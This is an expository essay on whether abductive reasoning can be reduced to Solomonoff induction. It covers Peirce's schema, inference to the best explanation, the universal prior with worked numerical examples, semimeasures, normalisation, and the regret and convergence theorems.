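# Can abduction be reduced to computation and probability? Solomonoff induction, universal inductors and their limits

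## What abduction is, and the claim that it reduces to computation and probability

Abduction is reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who infers a disease from a patient's symptoms reasons abductively, and so does someone who finds crumbs and an empty milk carton in the morning and concludes that somebody had a midnight snack. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether abduction is a separate kind of inference and whether anyone can write down rules for it.

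One ambitious answer is that abduction needs no rules or special faculty of its own, because a universal computer can generate every hypothesis that a program can express, and we can use probability theory to weigh those hypotheses against the evidence. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the best-known system of this kind in 1964. In 2016, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors introduced a computable relative, the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to logical sentences. A universal inductor is the variant that assigns probabilities to infinite sequences of bits.

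### Deduction, induction and abduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) opens with an example in which Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship. Someone tells you that she has just seen them jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. Your premises do not guarantee this. Tim and Harry may be former business partners who still had money to settle and reluctantly discussed it during their daily exercise. You also have no statistics about quarrels and joggers. You draw the conclusion because, if true, it would best explain what she saw.

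The discovery of Neptune follows the same pattern and involves deduction, induction and abduction. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. They had deduced that orbit from Newton's law of gravitation and the assumption that the solar system held only the seven known planets. An astronomer who noted that Uranus had strayed year after year, and expected it to stray again the next year, would have been reasoning by induction. That forecast might well have been right, but it would not have explained the deviation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, working independently, instead inferred by abduction that an eighth planet existed. They could have concluded that Newton's theory was wrong, but its long record of success made that a poor explanation. Observers found Neptune not much later.

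Induction and abduction are both uncertain because their conclusions go beyond their premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by what the reasoner appeals to. Someone reasoning inductively appeals only to observed frequencies, while someone reasoning abductively appeals to explanatory considerations, perhaps alongside frequencies. The distinction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may infer that all elephants are grey because that would explain the observations, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman treated induction in general as a special type of abduction.

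### Generating hypotheses and choosing among them

Peirce used the word for the business of coming up with hypotheses. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) he describes what sets it off: we expect something, the phenomenon surprises us, our habits of thinking are upset, and we feel "the need of a new idea". An inquirer then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from the new idea, and induction to judge it by how the tests turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces the schema that Peirce gave for the abductive step, which runs as follows:

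1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is "reason to suspect" that A is true.

The schema's conclusion is very weak. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning combines a substance with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the older theory that burning releases a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. A chemist who follows the schema has reason to suspect that each theory is true, although they contradict each other.

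Harry Frankfurt raised a more difficult objection in 1958. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema has already thought of A, and the inference cannot be the source of the new idea. Pfister (2022), in *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals*, reports a reply by a later commentator, Anderson, that the schema describes a logical order rather than a temporal one, so A can enter the premise and the conclusion at the same moment. This reply keeps the schema coherent but does not explain how people come up with A. Peirce's own account was that the suggestion "comes to us like a flash", thanks to a human instinct for guessing right within a few tries. According to Pfister, Peirce denied that there could be a method for producing hypotheses at will.

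Scholars still disagree about what Peirce meant by abduction. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* contrasts the reading that abduction generates hypotheses with another, that it ranks existing hypotheses by how far they deserve further investigation. Peirce added to the difficulty, admitting in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that he had once been so preoccupied with induction that he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction".

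Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean deciding which hypothesis to believe, which Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Cabrera gives the example of a bottle of beer that vanishes from his refrigerator while he is out. Thieving aliens or a thirsty wife would explain the loss, and he believes the better explanation. Peirce's schema includes no such comparison, and its conclusion is much weaker than belief. In the broad sense, abduction includes both generating hypotheses and choosing between them, while inference to the best explanation covers only the choosing. A reduction of abduction to something simpler must therefore account for both.

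Under the textbook rule, one infers from evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn that the candidate which best explains E is true. This rule has almost no content until someone defines its terms. Some philosophers hope for a purely formal definition of a candidate explanation, but none has won general agreement. "Best" usually means best on balance by the explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody understands these virtues particularly well. The rule also takes the list of candidates as given, so the chosen explanation may be only what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot".

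The meaning of "explains" is also disputed. Cabrera counts more than half a dozen rival models of explanation. On one, to explain a fact is to derive it from laws; on another, to cite its causes; on a third, to unify it with other facts. Wesley Salmon concluded that inference to the best explanation has "no clear meaning" until philosophers settle the matter. Peter Lipton answered that people apply the grammar of their language well without being able to state it. This is a fair defence of human practice, but anyone who wants to turn abduction into a calculation has to state what counts as an explanation.

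### Programs and machines

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and a bit string is a finite sequence of bits. Computers store letters, photographs and tables of planetary positions in this form. A program is a finite list of instructions, and we can also write it as a bit string.

Alan Turing gave the standard mathematical model of following instructions. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, writes the correct output and stops. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone accepts, Turing machines can do whatever a person could do by applying fixed rules without insight.

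Turing also showed that a single universal machine can simulate every other Turing machine. It takes a description of a Turing machine, followed by an input, and carries out the steps that machine would take on that input. Ordinary computers are universal machines except that their memory is limited. We can therefore list every program by choosing one universal machine and listing all bit strings in order of length.

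Some programs run for ever, and no general method can tell which. This is the halting problem. To see why it can't be solved, suppose a program called Check could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then build a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses Check to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary loops for ever if Check answers "stops", and stops if Check answers "runs for ever". Given its own text, Contrary stops exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible, so Check cannot exist. Sterkenburg (2026) notes a closely related fact in *Solomonoff Induction*. Although it is easy to list every program, no computable procedure can list all and only the functions that give an output for every input.

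### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

Probability enters as a measure of how strongly a reasoner believes something. The prior of a hypothesis, P(H), is its probability before the evidence comes in. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability that the hypothesis should have afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

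P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses in play.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for Tim and Harry. Suppose the prior probability is 0.10 that they have reconciled, 0.05 that they are still feuding but have business to settle, and 0.85 that they are still feuding and have nothing to discuss. Suppose also that the probability of their jogging together is 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0001 on these hypotheses respectively. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.02, 0.001 and 0.000085. Dividing the first product by the sum of all three gives a probability of about 95 per cent that they have reconciled.

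Suppose you had also known that the two men were partners with unsettled accounts, so that unfinished business had a prior probability of 0.50 and the idle feud 0.40. The same sighting would then give the reconciliation a probability of about 67 per cent. Philosophers regard it as a mark of abduction that a further premise can undo a conclusion that was reasonable without it. Bayes' rule reproduces this behaviour without using the concept of explanation.

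### The reduction claim

Some philosophers already accept part of this picture. Dellsén holds that abductive reasoning is a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong went further in *Does Abductive Reasoning really exist?*, arguing that past cases supply the probability of flu given a fever and a cough and that deduction then picks out the most probable disease, leaving no role for abduction. Other members replied that Bayes' rule sorts existing hypotheses but does not generate new ones. Peirce would have agreed with them and gone further. According to The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on his thought, he held that abduction has its own standard of correctness, which reduces neither to deductive validity nor to inductive strength. According to the same work, it is doubtful that he produced a convincing argument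 for this, so the question is open.

The universal computer is meant to fill the gap that the forum's members pointed out. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes Solomonoff's method as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions, meaning a weighted sum of the probabilities they assign to the data. Its advocates usually present it as a solution to the problem of induction, but a contributor to the same forum suggested that "Solomonoff abduction" would be a better name, while warning that the idea might be quite wrong. The method's hypotheses are programs that would produce the evidence, so it appeals to something behind the data and not just to frequencies within it. That would make it abduction by the encyclopedia's criterion.

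The suggestion depends on assuming that a hypothesis that would produce the evidence would also explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually no philosopher of science now thinks that entailing the facts is enough to explain them. The suggestion fits Peirce's account even less well, because in his account the new idea comes after a surprise, whereas Solomonoff's method gives every program its prior weight before the first bit arrives.

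The full reduction claim has four parts, and any of them could fail while the others stand.

The encoding claim is that one can write any evidence as bits. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a tutorial by advocates of the method, includes the heading "Everything can be encoded as binary". It is hard to dispute that this is possible, but somebody has to choose what goes into the string. Even a report that two men were jogging together already divides the scene into people, activities and company. One participant in the LessWrong exchange observed that Bayes' rule does not specify what a "scratchy throat" or a "cold" is. They thought that limited reasoners need such concepts, but that a perfect reasoner could do without them, starting from the possible laws of physics.

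Coverage is the claim that the programs of a universal machine include every hypothesis worth having. The tutorial's slogan for this is "Hypotheses are algorithms". These hypotheses can involve chance. In Sterkenburg's formal statement, a hypothesis is a computable rule μ that gives a probability to every finite bit string. The empty string gets probability 1, and the probabilities of the two one-bit continuations of a string x add up to the probability of x: μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A fair coin gives each string of length t the probability 2^−t, while a deterministic law puts all its probability on a single infinite sequence. This definition excludes any process that no program can describe. The claim that such processes never occur is an assumption about nature, which Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. A weaker position is that people can only use computable methods of prediction, whatever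 nature does, but this concerns the best that a predictor can do rather than the truth about the world.

Weighting is the claim that a prior over programs, together with Bayes' rule, can take the place of explanatory judgement. Suppose a reasoner has three hypotheses about a binary string: it is all 1s (weight 1/4), it alternates 1010 and so on (weight 1/4), or a fair coin generates it (weight 1/2). After each bit, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After 1111, the alternating hypothesis has weight 0, "all 1s" has 8/9 and the coin has 1/9, so the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or 17/18. The reasoner never has to judge which hypothesis is the best explanation. If some hypotheses are better explanations than others, the difference must appear in the likelihoods or the starting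 weights. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions have the same likelihoods, so only the prior can separate them, and Solomonoff's prior favours short programs.

Feasibility is the claim that the result can guide a reasoner limited to computable methods. At first glance, it seems the least secure of the four claims. Solomonoff noted in 1964 that the mixture over all computable hypotheses is not computable, and one of the forum's critics dismissed the whole approach, arguing that nobody can use it. Defenders of feasibility need to either show that a reasoner can approximate the mixture well enough to be useful or find a computable system that does the same job.

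## Solomonoff's universal prior, step by step

In the earlier example of three hypotheses about a binary string, the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 were simply chosen. In Solomonoff's universal prior, a universal machine determines both the hypotheses and their weights.

### From Carnap to Levin

Solomonoff took the problem from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, with whom he studied in Chicago around 1951. Carnap wanted an inductive logic, a rule of calculation that would take evidence e and a hypothesis h and return a number for how far e supports h. As Sterkenburg explains in *Universal Prediction* (2018), Carnap first gave a value m to every complete description of a possible state of affairs, before any evidence came in. He then defined the degree of confirmation as a ratio:

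c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e)

If each individual in a series either has a certain property or lacks it, a complete description of the series is a bit string. Carnap considered giving the same probability to all strings of the same length. The next bit is then a 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before, as with a fair coin, so a reasoner who starts from these probabilities never learns anything. Carnap rejected them for that reason. The function he proposed in 1950 does learn. After t bits of which n are zeros, it gives the next bit probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) of being a zero, so after eight zeros in a row a ninth has probability 9/10. But its predictions depend only on the counts, so after 01010101 the probability of a zero is 5/10, and it would still be 1/2 after a million alternating bits. Carnap had designed the function for individuals in no particular order, though, and regarded ordered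 sequences as work for later.

Solomonoff kept Carnap's ratio but replaced the initial probabilities. He circulated a preliminary report in 1960 and published "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" in two parts in 1964. He gave high initial probability to strings whose descriptions are "short and/or numerous", where a description of a string is an input that makes a universal machine produce it. His presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the exact form around 1970, and the definition below is essentially Levin's.

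Solomonoff wrote that his methods were meant to "bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws", and he later praised Carnap's function for going straight from data to probabilities without considering theories. He did not set out to build a theory of explanation, so calling his programs hypotheses adds an interpretation to the mathematics. This interpretation is natural, because the same prior has a second form in which the hypotheses appear explicitly, but it needs its own defence.

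### The machine and its programs

The definition uses a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* as a Turing machine with three tapes. The machine reads bits from an input tape, does its intermediate work on a second tape, where it can move back and forth, and writes bits to an output tape. It moves in only one direction on the input and output tapes and cannot erase its output, so reading more input can only lengthen the output. If some input makes it write 0101, any longer input that begins with that input makes it write something that starts with 0101. The machine also never has to stop, which suits data that keep arriving.

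A universal monotone machine, U, can simulate every other monotone machine. Its input starts with a header that identifies the machine to simulate, and U runs that machine on the rest of the input. No header is the beginning of another, so U can always determine where the header ends.

Suppose that U has these three headers, and ignore all others:

- 00 makes U write zeros for ever.
- 010 makes U copy the rest of its input to the output.
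- 01100 makes U write 010101… for ever.

A program for a string x is a finite input that makes U write output beginning with x. It is minimal if no shorter beginning of the same input also does this. For x = 0101, the input 01100 is a minimal program. The input 011001 also produces 0101, but it is not minimal because its last bit is unnecessary. A minimal program need not be the shortest one. The seven-bit input 0100101, made up of the copying header 010 and the data 0101, is also a minimal program for 0101 because all seven bits are needed to produce the string.

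### Random input and the sum over programs

The universal prior M(x) is the probability that U writes output beginning with x when a fair coin toss determines each bit of its input tape.

A tape filled in this way begins with a particular program p with probability 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the tape can begin with at most one of them, and we can add up their probabilities:

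M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all minimal programs p for x

If the sum also included 011000 and 011001, it would count the same coin tosses twice, because every tape that begins with either also begins with 01100.

Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a string can have a high prior either because one short program produces it or because many longer ones do. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect this to two maxims. Epicurus held that we should keep every theory consistent with the observations, while William of Ockham is supposed to have advised discarding all but the simplest. The universal prior follows Epicurus by keeping every program that fits, but it follows Ockham only loosely, since it gives long programs little weight instead of discarding them.

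It also shows how Solomonoff used the values that Carnap had rejected. Carnap's fair coin makes all output strings of the same length equally probable, and nothing can be learned from it. Solomonoff applied the fair coin to the input instead. All inputs of the same length are equally probable, but the universal machine converts them into a very uneven distribution over outputs.

To predict the next bit b after seeing x, we take Carnap's ratio:

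M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

This formula already includes Bayesian updating. A program whose output doesn't match the data drops out of the sum, the remaining programs keep their weights, and the division rescales them.

### A worked example

With the three headers above, "all zeros" has a 2-bit program and so a weight of 1/4. "Fair coin" has a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, and "alternate 0 and 1" has a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. Suppose the data are 0101.

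The zeros program fails at the second bit, so it contributes nothing. The alternating program produces 0101 without reading further input, so it contributes its full 1/32, or 4/128. The copying header produces 0101 only if the next four input bits are 0101, which has probability 1/16, so it contributes 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/128. The total is M(0101) = 5/128, with 4/5 from the alternating program and 1/5 from the copying header, which acts as a fair coin. The next bit is 0 with probability 1 under the alternating program and 1/2 under the coin, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 4/5 + (1/5 × 1/2) = 0.9. Carnap's 1950 function gives 0.5 on the same data.

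| Data so far | M(data) | All zeros | Fair coin | Alternate | Probability that the next bit alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/32 | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 0.18 |
| 01 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 0101 | 5/128 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.90 |
| 01010101 | 65/2048 | 0 | 1/65 | 64/65 | 0.99 |

After one bit, "all zeros" is well ahead, so a 1 would be surprising. The second bit is a 1, which rules out "all zeros" and leaves the other two hypotheses equally probable. The coin started with four times the weight of the alternating program, but it gave each of the two bits a probability of only 1/2. From then on, each alternating bit doubles the odds of the alternating program over the coin.

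The arithmetic is the same as in any Bayesian calculation, but the machine expresses both priors and likelihoods as program lengths in bits. Under the coin hypothesis, the program for 0101 is the 3-bit header plus a copy of the data, 7 bits in all. For any hypothesis, the program's length is the length of the header plus one bit for every bit of data that the hypothesis leaves to a fair coin. The alternating hypothesis has a longer header but leaves nothing to chance, so it becomes more probable than the coin hypothesis once the data are long enough.

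If the ninth bit broke the pattern, the probability of the alternating hypothesis would drop to 0, and only the coin would remain in this small example. The full prior would still have many other candidates, such as a program that alternates for eight bits and then writes only ones. Such programs are in the sum from the start at very low weight, and their relative weight grows when simpler programs fail to match the data.

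### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. Solomonoff had a version of the idea in 1964. Kolmogorov arrived at it independently in 1965 while looking for a definition of randomness. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin also arrived at it independently.

Kolmogorov complexity has several variants. The most common one, K(x), requires the machine to write exactly x and then halt, so a program for a million zeros must include information about when to stop. The variant closest to the universal prior, which Sterkenburg writes Km(x), only requires output that begins with x. Under this variant, the two-bit program 00 on the small machine above is a program for a string of zeros of any length.

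Km(x) depends only on the shortest program for x, while M(x) adds up the contributions of all the minimal programs. The shortest program contributes one term of that sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−Km(x) and can be greater. In the example, the alternating program and the copying header followed by 01 both produce the string 01 with 5 bits. The string's complexity is therefore 5. One of these programs alone would give it probability 1/32, but together they make M(01) equal to 1/16, the same as a single 4-bit program would. For 01010101, the shortest program contributes 64/65 of the total, so including the others makes little difference.

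Like many popular accounts, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives only a rough guide to the prior when it introduces the probabilities as inversely proportional to Kolmogorov complexity. One extra bit is enough to halve a program's weight, whereas under inverse proportionality its length would have to double. M(x) also counts programs other than the shortest. Replacing M(x) with 2^−Km(x) does not fix the description, because according to Sterkenburg the two quantities differ by more than a constant factor.

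Relying only on the shortest program that fits the data is something like inference to the best explanation. After 0101, someone who did this would be certain that the next bit is a 0. The universal prior gives that a probability of 0.9, because it averages over all the hypotheses that fit the data. If abduction means accepting an explanation, the prior needs an additional rule for when to accept one.

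### Where probability leaks away

In the example, every program that wrote 0101 went on to write more. But a program can also write a few bits and then write no more, either because it halts or because it keeps computing forever without output.

Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis, a 7-bit program that writes 0101 and then nothing more. Its weight is 1/128, so M(0101) rises from 5/128 to 6/128. But M(01010) = 9/256 and M(01011) = 1/256, which add up to only 5/128, because the fourth program doesn't write a fifth bit. Dividing by M(0101) gives a probability of 0.75 that the next bit is 0 and about 0.08 that it is 1, so the two probabilities sum to 5/6 instead of 1.

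A probability-like assignment that allows such losses is called a semimeasure. It satisfies

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

where a true probability measure would have an equals sign.

We cannot simply delete the faulty programs from the list. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs define a proper probability measure. This is the same kind of obstacle as the halting problem.

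Wood and colleagues proved that every universal prior loses some probability after every string. Any program that writes a string x of n bits can be put inside a larger program that runs it until it has written n bits and then stops, so that the output is exactly x. The larger program is longer than the original by a fixed number of bits plus K(n), the number of bits needed to specify n. Programs that stop right after x therefore always contribute at least a fraction c × 2^−K(n) of M(x), where c is a positive constant that does not depend on x.

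We can read the missing probability literally, as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg objects that this fits poorly with the claim that we can encode everything in the bit string, since we could then encode the end of the sequence too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar construction, which adds a special end symbol that no ordinary symbol may follow. The semimeasure then becomes a proper measure over the larger alphabet. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of ending. They suggest that we could just as naturally read it as ignorance and consider every way of distributing it among the possible next symbols. In the example, distributing the missing sixth would put the probability of a 0 anywhere between 9/12 and 11/12.

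### What normalising changes

The usual remedy, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the programs that have fallen silent and rescale the rest at each step:

Mnorm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

We give the empty string probability 1 and multiply these step-by-step predictions together to get the normalised prior of a longer string. In the example, the probabilities for the bit after 0101 return to 0.9 and 0.1. Normalising leaves the ratio between the two predictions unchanged and makes them sum to 1.

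Neth wants this because incoherent probabilities expose a reasoner to certain loss. Suppose a bookmaker uses the unnormalised figures as prices. A ticket that pays £1 if the next bit is a 0 costs 75p, and one that pays £1 if it is a 1 costs about 8p. A customer can buy both for about 83p and is sure to collect £1. The bookmaker's loss is certain only if there will be a next bit. If the sequence can end, both tickets may pay nothing, so whether the leak is irrational depends on how we interpret it.

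Normalising also makes the prior harder to approximate. The unnormalised prior is semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. We run all the inputs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to the total as soon as it writes x. Normalising involves dividing by a sum that is itself still rising, so the estimates can move down as well as up. Sterkenburg notes that the normalised prior is only limit-computable. Its estimates converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how close they are. (Dividing M(xb) by M(x) to get an ordinary prediction causes the same problem.) There is also more than one way to normalise, as Neth acknowledges, and the choice of universal machine does not settle which to use. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way of redistributing the lost probability.

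### The prior as a mixture of hypotheses

The second form of the prior starts from hypotheses instead of programs. We list all the semicomputable semimeasures, ν1, ν2, ν3 and so on, give each a positive weight, and add:

ξ(x) = w1 × ν1(x) + w2 × ν2(x) + w3 × ν3(x) + …

The weights need only be semicomputable, like the hypotheses themselves, and they may not add up to more than 1.

This class of hypotheses is wider than the computable probability measures in the coverage claim. It includes hypotheses under which the data may stop at some point, and hypotheses whose probabilities we can only approximate from below. Levin widened the class because no computable procedure can list exactly the computable measures, whereas one can list all the semicomputable semimeasures. This is possible because each semimeasure describes the output of some monotone machine on coin-toss input, and we can list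 the machines. Sterkenburg considers semimeasures primarily a formal necessity, and finds it less natural to assume that the data come from one of them than from a computable measure. So the reduction claim's candidate explanations include some that nobody would have proposed for their own sake.

To get from the first form to the second, sort U's programs by their headers. All programs with the same header share the factor 2^−ℓ(header). What remains of their sum is the probability that the imitated machine writes x when its input is random, which is exactly ν(x) for that machine. The universal prior is therefore a mixture in which each hypothesis has the weight 2^−ℓ(header). In the worked example:

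M(0101) = (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 1/16) + (1/32 × 1) = 5/128

This also explains how deterministic programs can represent hypotheses about chance. The header specifies the hypothesis, and the random bits after it on the tape supply all the randomness. The copying header represents a fair coin because it copies those bits straight to the output. Slightly more complex programs can represent other kinds of chance. For example, a program that reads its input two bits at a time, writing a 1 if both are 1s and a 0 otherwise, behaves like a biased coin that gives a 1 a quarter of the time.

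We can also go in the other direction, from a mixture to a universal machine whose prior equals that mixture. Suppose the mixture gives some hypothesis the weight 3/8. Since 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8, we can give that hypothesis two headers, one of 2 bits and one of 3. We do the same for every other hypothesis, splitting each weight into powers of 1/2. A standard theorem guarantees that enough headers of the right lengths exist, none of them the beginning of another, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1.

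Wood and colleagues used these two steps to prove that both forms define exactly the same class of priors, except on the empty string, to which M always gives probability 1 and the mixture always gives less. Mathematicians had previously known only that each form is at least a constant fraction of the other. Sterkenburg calls the result a representation theorem and extends it by showing that computable weights that add up to exactly 1 are enough to obtain the whole class. The fair coin on the input tape can also be replaced by any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

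The theorem shows that choosing a universal machine is the same as choosing a set of weights over hypotheses. Solomonoff's definition therefore still requires somebody to choose the weights, but the choice is less visible because they do it by choosing a machine.

M(x) is a sum that includes w × ν(x) for every hypothesis ν in the class, so it can never be smaller than any of these terms. This means M dominates ν: it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that ν gives it. In the example, M(x) is at least 1/32 of the probability that the alternating hypothesis gives x, however long x is. The proofs that the prior predicts well depend on dominance.

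Some semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others without being universal priors. Wood and colleagues construct one by taking a dominating semimeasure, halving its values on all strings of two or more bits, and giving the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The result still dominates every semimeasure in the class, but it isn't a universal prior, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to 1 and a universal prior's always sum to less than 1. They leave open whether Solomonoff's priors have any advantage for prediction over these other dominating semimeasures.

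## What the universal prior is proved to achieve

The case for Solomonoff's prior depends on theorems about prediction, and the main ones follow from domination. They show that M predicts almost as well as any single hypothesis in its mixture, without anyone having to choose that hypothesis in advance.

### The regret bound

M dominates every hypothesis νi in its mixture, by a factor equal to that hypothesis's weight:

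M(x) ≥ wi × νi(x)

We can score predictions by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss.

If we multiply a predictor's step-by-step probabilities together, we get the probability that it gives to the whole string. Logarithms turn products into sums, so its total log loss on a string x is minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking minus logarithms of both sides of the inequality reverses it:

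−log M(x) ≤ −log νi(x) − log wi

M's regret relative to νi is the amount by which its total loss exceeds νi's. The inequality shows that this regret is at most −log wi for any string, however long. A hypothesis with a 1,000-bit header has a weight of 2^−1000, so M loses at most 1,000 bits more than that hypothesis does. Over a million bits of data, this averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

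The small machine with three headers shows the bound at work. The table gives total log losses, in bits, on alternating data.

| Data | M | Alternate | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 4.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 0101 | 4.68 | 0 | 4 |
| 01010101 | 4.98 | 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 alternating bits | 5.00 | 0 | 1,000 |

The alternating program has a 5-bit header, so M's loss on the alternating sequence never exceeds 5 bits. Most of this loss comes from the first two bits of data, before they have ruled out "all zeros". The fair coin has a 3-bit header, so M loses at most 3 bits more than the fair coin on any data.

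The proof works for any mixture that gives every hypothesis a positive weight, whether or not the weights favour short programs. But it depends on scoring predictions by log loss. Sterkenburg explains that for other ways of scoring them, a comparable guarantee, where one is possible at all, requires a different rule for updating the weights.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares M with a rival predictor. A theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978 compares M's probabilities with the true ones, on the assumption that the data come from some computable probability measure μ. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, state it as follows:

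E[ Σ (M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))² ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

Here x is the data so far. At each step, we square the difference between M's probability that the next bit is a 1 and the true probability, and we add up these squares over the whole infinite sequence. E is the average of this total over the sequences μ might generate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

The constant follows from the regret bound. If μ has weight 2^−K(μ), then M's regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural logarithms, on every sequence and therefore on average. The average regret at a single step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With two possible outcomes, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to an outcome. The sum of the squared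 differences over all steps is therefore at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to it, so we should expect at most about 35,000 such predictions, or about 95 years' worth at one a day. The real number may be much smaller. The theorem doesn't determine when the errors will come, so M could predict well for a long time and then badly for a while. But because the total is finite, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

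We can get a better figure if μ is a deterministic law. Such a law predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss, so M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. M loses at least 0.152 bits each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 0.9 or less, so this can happen at most about 6,600 times. It loses at least 1 bit each time that probability is 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. These limits hold for the actual sequence and not just on average.

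Solomonoff's theorem concerns only the next bit, but Sterkenburg also derives convergence from an older theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which covers any event in the rest of the sequence. For example, M's probability that at least half of the next hundred bits will be 1s converges to the true probability. This stronger result doesn't give a figure for the total error.

### Reliability and optimality

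We can read these theorems as guaranteeing either reliability or optimality, in Sterkenburg's terms. A reliable predictor converges to the true probabilities. An optimal one does nearly as well as any other available predictor, even if none of them does well.

The convergence theorem supports reliability if a computable process generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this assumption by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, by which the computable measures would include essentially every conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg objects that the thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules. A conclusion about nature would require a much bolder physical thesis, for which he sees little justification. Even a biased coin can violate the assumption, since almost all real numbers between 0 and 1 are incomputable, and any of them could be the coin's bias. M might still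 predict such a coin well, because some computable biases are as close to the true one as we like, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Optimality requires no assumption about the source of the data. We can treat the hypotheses in the mixture as forecasters rather than as accounts of how the world works. Bayes' rule then pools their predictions, weighting each forecaster by its record. The regret bound guarantees that the pool does nearly as well as its best member on every sequence, even one that no program could produce.

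This reading instead assumes that every usable method of prediction is computable, since otherwise M does not compete with everything that anyone could use. That is easier to believe than the corresponding claim about nature, which, as the statistician Mark Schervish remarked, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". But it can still be doubted. During the 2010 World Cup, an octopus called Paul picked the winners of football matches by choosing between two food containers, and Sterkenburg asks whether Paul is a computable method of prediction. If people can use natural processes as forecasters, the assumption about predictors is also an assumption about nature.

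The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction along similar lines in the 1930s. He accepted that nobody could show that induction would always succeed, but argued that it would succeed if any method did. He compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels for a path with his stick. The man doesn't know where the path leads, but if there is a way out, he will find it this way.

Reichenbach's own method estimates the long-run proportion of 1s by the proportion observed so far. If the long-run proportion has a limit, the method will find it, and if there is no limit, no method can find one. Critics replied that infinitely many other rules find the same limit, and that some sequences without a limit are easy to predict. One such sequence consists of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The proportion of 1s keeps swinging between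 about one third and two thirds, but a short program predicts every bit.

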